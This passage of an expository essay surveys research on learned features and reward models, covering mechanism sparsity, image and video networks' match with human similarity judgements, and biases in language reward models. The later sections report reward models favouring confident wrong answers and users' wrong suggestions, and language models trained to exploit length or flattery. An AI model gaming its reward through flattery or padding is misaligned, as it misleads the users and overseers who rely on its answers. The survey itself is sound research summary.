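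*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves theorems that make this reply precise. If each action affects only a few factors, or each factor depends on only a few earlier ones, a method can recover the factors by learning what affects each factor and preferring the solution with the fewest connections. Suppose one action changes only speed and another only height. This world has two connections between actions and factors when described by $s$ and $h$, but four when described by $u$ and $v$, because each action changes both $u$ and $v$. Preferring fewer connections therefore picks out $s$ and $h$, though not their order or units. The result also requires the actions and earlier states to have sufficiently varied effects, and the observations to determine the factors, as the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*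 (2023) explains.

This is a good reply to the theorem, but it supports REED less than it seems to. REED is trained to predict the next state, and its training doesn't reward having few connections. If its state features were blends like $u$ and $v$, the later layers could undo the blending and make the same predictions, so the loss would be the same.

A preference for few connections might also lead to the wrong concepts. Each motor of a robot arm directly drives one joint, so the simplest description of the arm's dynamics is probably a list of joint angles and speeds. But the owner cares about the height of the mug, which depends on almost every joint. The recovered factors would be real and cleanly separated, but not the ones people use.

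### An outcome and a courtesy

How much it helps to learn dynamics should therefore depend on the preference. For example, an owner may not want coffee spilled. Tilting the mug changes where the coffee goes, so training a network to predict the next state strongly favours encoding the tilt. Metcalf and colleagues' argument that people judge behaviour by its outcomes fits this case well.

The owner may also not want the arm to reach across a guest's face. If the guest in the recordings is a figure that never reacts, the arm's next position is the same whether it passes in front of the face or behind the head. The network may encode where the arm and the guest are, but predicting the next position doesn't require combining them into a feature for rudeness. Distance from the person, one of the four features in SIRL's robot-arm test, is a similar concept. Bobu and colleagues report the probe's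 error averaged over all four, so we can't tell whether the autoencoder did especially badly on this one.

Preferences about manner fall in between. Speed affects the next state, so prediction should preserve it, but hesitation is a pattern that lasts several seconds, and a network that predicts one step ahead doesn't need a feature for it.

If the recordings included real guests who leaned back or stopped talking in response to rudeness, representing rudeness would help a model predict what happens next. This suggests that the source of the data may matter more than the objective. A simulator contains physics, but photographs, videos and text made by people also contain a lot of information about what people notice and value.

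### What photographs teach

Most tests of how well image networks match human similarity judgements use THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. The network has to predict which of three images a person would pick as the odd one out. Random guessing is right 33% of the time, and the highest achievable accuracy is about 67% because people often disagree with each other.

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a network's training data and objective affected its agreement with people, while its size and architecture had almost no effect. Image classification accuracy also barely correlated with agreement (0.099). Among self-supervised networks, contrastive ones, which learned to tell an altered copy of an image from other images, agreed with people more than those that only matched copies to each other. This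 is some reason to prefer contrastive objectives.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested newer networks in three versions: unmodified, linearly transformed to fit human judgements, and fine-tuned on artificial judgements from a teacher network that had learned from people.

| Network | Trained on | Unmodified | Linear transformation | Fine-tuned |
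|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images only | 51.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| DINOv1 | Images only | 46.8% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 43.2% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B | Images with category labels | 34.9% | 45.5% | 60.5% |

Before any adjustment, the two self-supervised networks matched human judgments more closely than the network trained on text and far more closely than the one trained on category labels. The jump in the fourth column shows that much of the remaining mismatch arose because the networks gave the wrong weight to information they already contained, as with the features $h$, $l$ and $10c$ in the earlier example. A reward layer can also correct the weights, but it has to learn them from preference labels, and any robot's owner will give far fewer of these than the 4.7 million human answers in THINGS.

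These scores could also overstate the match. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that people mostly sort the three images by broad category because the images are chosen at random. A network could therefore score well by telling a cat from a candelabra, without representing details such as how full a cup is.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*. They computed the distances between all 1,854 objects for people and for each network, removed the names, and searched for the matching of objects that best aligned the two sets of distances. A network passes only if its pattern of distances is detailed enough to identify each object.

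Some networks trained on images with text matched about 20% of the objects correctly, and one highlighted example matched 26%. Some networks trained on category labels reached about 10%. No self-supervised network did better than chance, and the best solution found for any of them matched 1.5%. The contrastive self-supervised networks did form clusters that resembled human categories such as animals and vehicles, about as well as networks trained on labels. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances was about 0.4 for both groups, so it doesn't reveal the difference in matching.

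Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language is important for fine detail, which is plausible, but they tested older self-supervised networks and not DINO. When Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people about three images from the same category, unmodified DINOv1 agreed with people's choices 63% of the time, close to the ceiling of 66%. Both results can be right, because identifying one object among 1,854 is much harder than choosing among three.

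*Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement comes from which objects appear together in photographs. Objects that often appear together also tend to seem similar to people (a rank correlation of 0.37), and the network layers that best encode these patterns tend to match human judgements best. The patterns partly reflect how people arrange objects, such as putting cups on tables. The replay buffer of a robot arm alone with one button has no such patterns, so a network trained on it with the same objective would probably learn much less about human concepts.

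### What videos of people teach

Videos are a better test of whether features capture courtesy. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, showed 245 people three-second clips of two people interacting. Participants saw three clips at a time and picked the odd one out, focusing on what the people were doing. The networks tested included V-JEPA 2, which learned from about a million hours of video by predicting embeddings. It is the closest large-scale match to REED's objective, although its training used no preference labels.

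The table shows how much of the variation in human similarity judgements each model explained on 50 new clips.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, smaller | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2, larger | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| X3D-M, the best unmodified video model | 0.124 | not tested |
| A language model given only captions | 0.134 | not tested |
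| Ceiling, from the consistency of the human answers | 0.213 | |

A language model given one-sentence captions organised the clips more like people did than any unmodified video model, even though the participants never saw the captions. Learning to predict a huge amount of human video was therefore not enough to produce a human-like organisation. This is the best available evidence that prediction alone will not capture manner and courtesy.

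The results after fine-tuning are more encouraging. Garcia and Isik updated less than 2% of each network's parameters, and both versions of V-JEPA then outperformed the captions. Fine-tuning on similarities between captions instead of human judgements reached a score of only 0.123, so the human judgements contained information that the captions lacked. Fine-tuning also made linear probes more accurate at recovering how positive, energetic or dominant an interaction was, though nobody had trained the networks on those qualities. In a separate test with animated geometric shapes, accuracy at recognising the social interaction rose from 55% to 81%, about the level at which people agree with each other.

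This supports Bobu and colleagues' suggestion that self-supervised training and similarity judgements complement each other. The pretrained network apparently contained much of the relevant information, and tens of thousands of human judgements made it usable. But the participants, whose average age was 19.5, came from one US university platform, and ideas of courtesy vary between cultures. Sorting clips the way people do also doesn't show which behaviour a particular owner would prefer.

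### Reward models for language

Language reward models test on a large scale whether human-made data solve the problem. Each starts from a network trained to predict words in a vast amount of text, and is then trained on choices between answers made by people or other models, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss. These networks represent far more about human concepts than a robot's reward model does. If good features were enough, their rewards should depend on the quality of an answer and not on superficial traits.

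In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that superficial traits biased all five reward models they tested, including one that led a major benchmark. To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either short (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model preferred padded answers. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove that bias, preferred shorter answers, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

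All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases from the features. They averaged the network's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with activations $a$, they removed the part that lies along that direction:

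$$a' = a - (p \cdot a)\,p$$

If $a$ is (3, 4) and $p$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This reduced the hedging and length biases. Accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% with the length correction. So these reward models had something close to a separate feature for length, which is a human concept, but the reward still gave it the wrong weight. Having the right concepts doesn't ensure that the preference labels will lead to the right weights.

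The tendency to side with the user was harder to remove. Suppressing agreement with wrong suggestions also suppressed agreement with correct ones, or had other drawbacks, which suggests that the network's features didn't cleanly separate the two kinds of agreement.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that even length can legitimately correlate with reward to some extent, because longer answers often contain more information. It also describes evidence that a language model trained to exploit either length or flattery also gets worse on the other. A fix for one trait can therefore shift the problem to another.

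Pretraining can also give a reward model preferences that are not in the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models had the same developer and the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

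Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed over the first third of training but did not close. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to mostly close it, and a gap between other models built on Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original network. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the controlled comparison is strong evidence that pretrained features influence the reward wherever the labels don't determine it. A few hundred labels from a robot's owner would leave much more of a pretrained network's reward undetermined than 77,000 preferences do.
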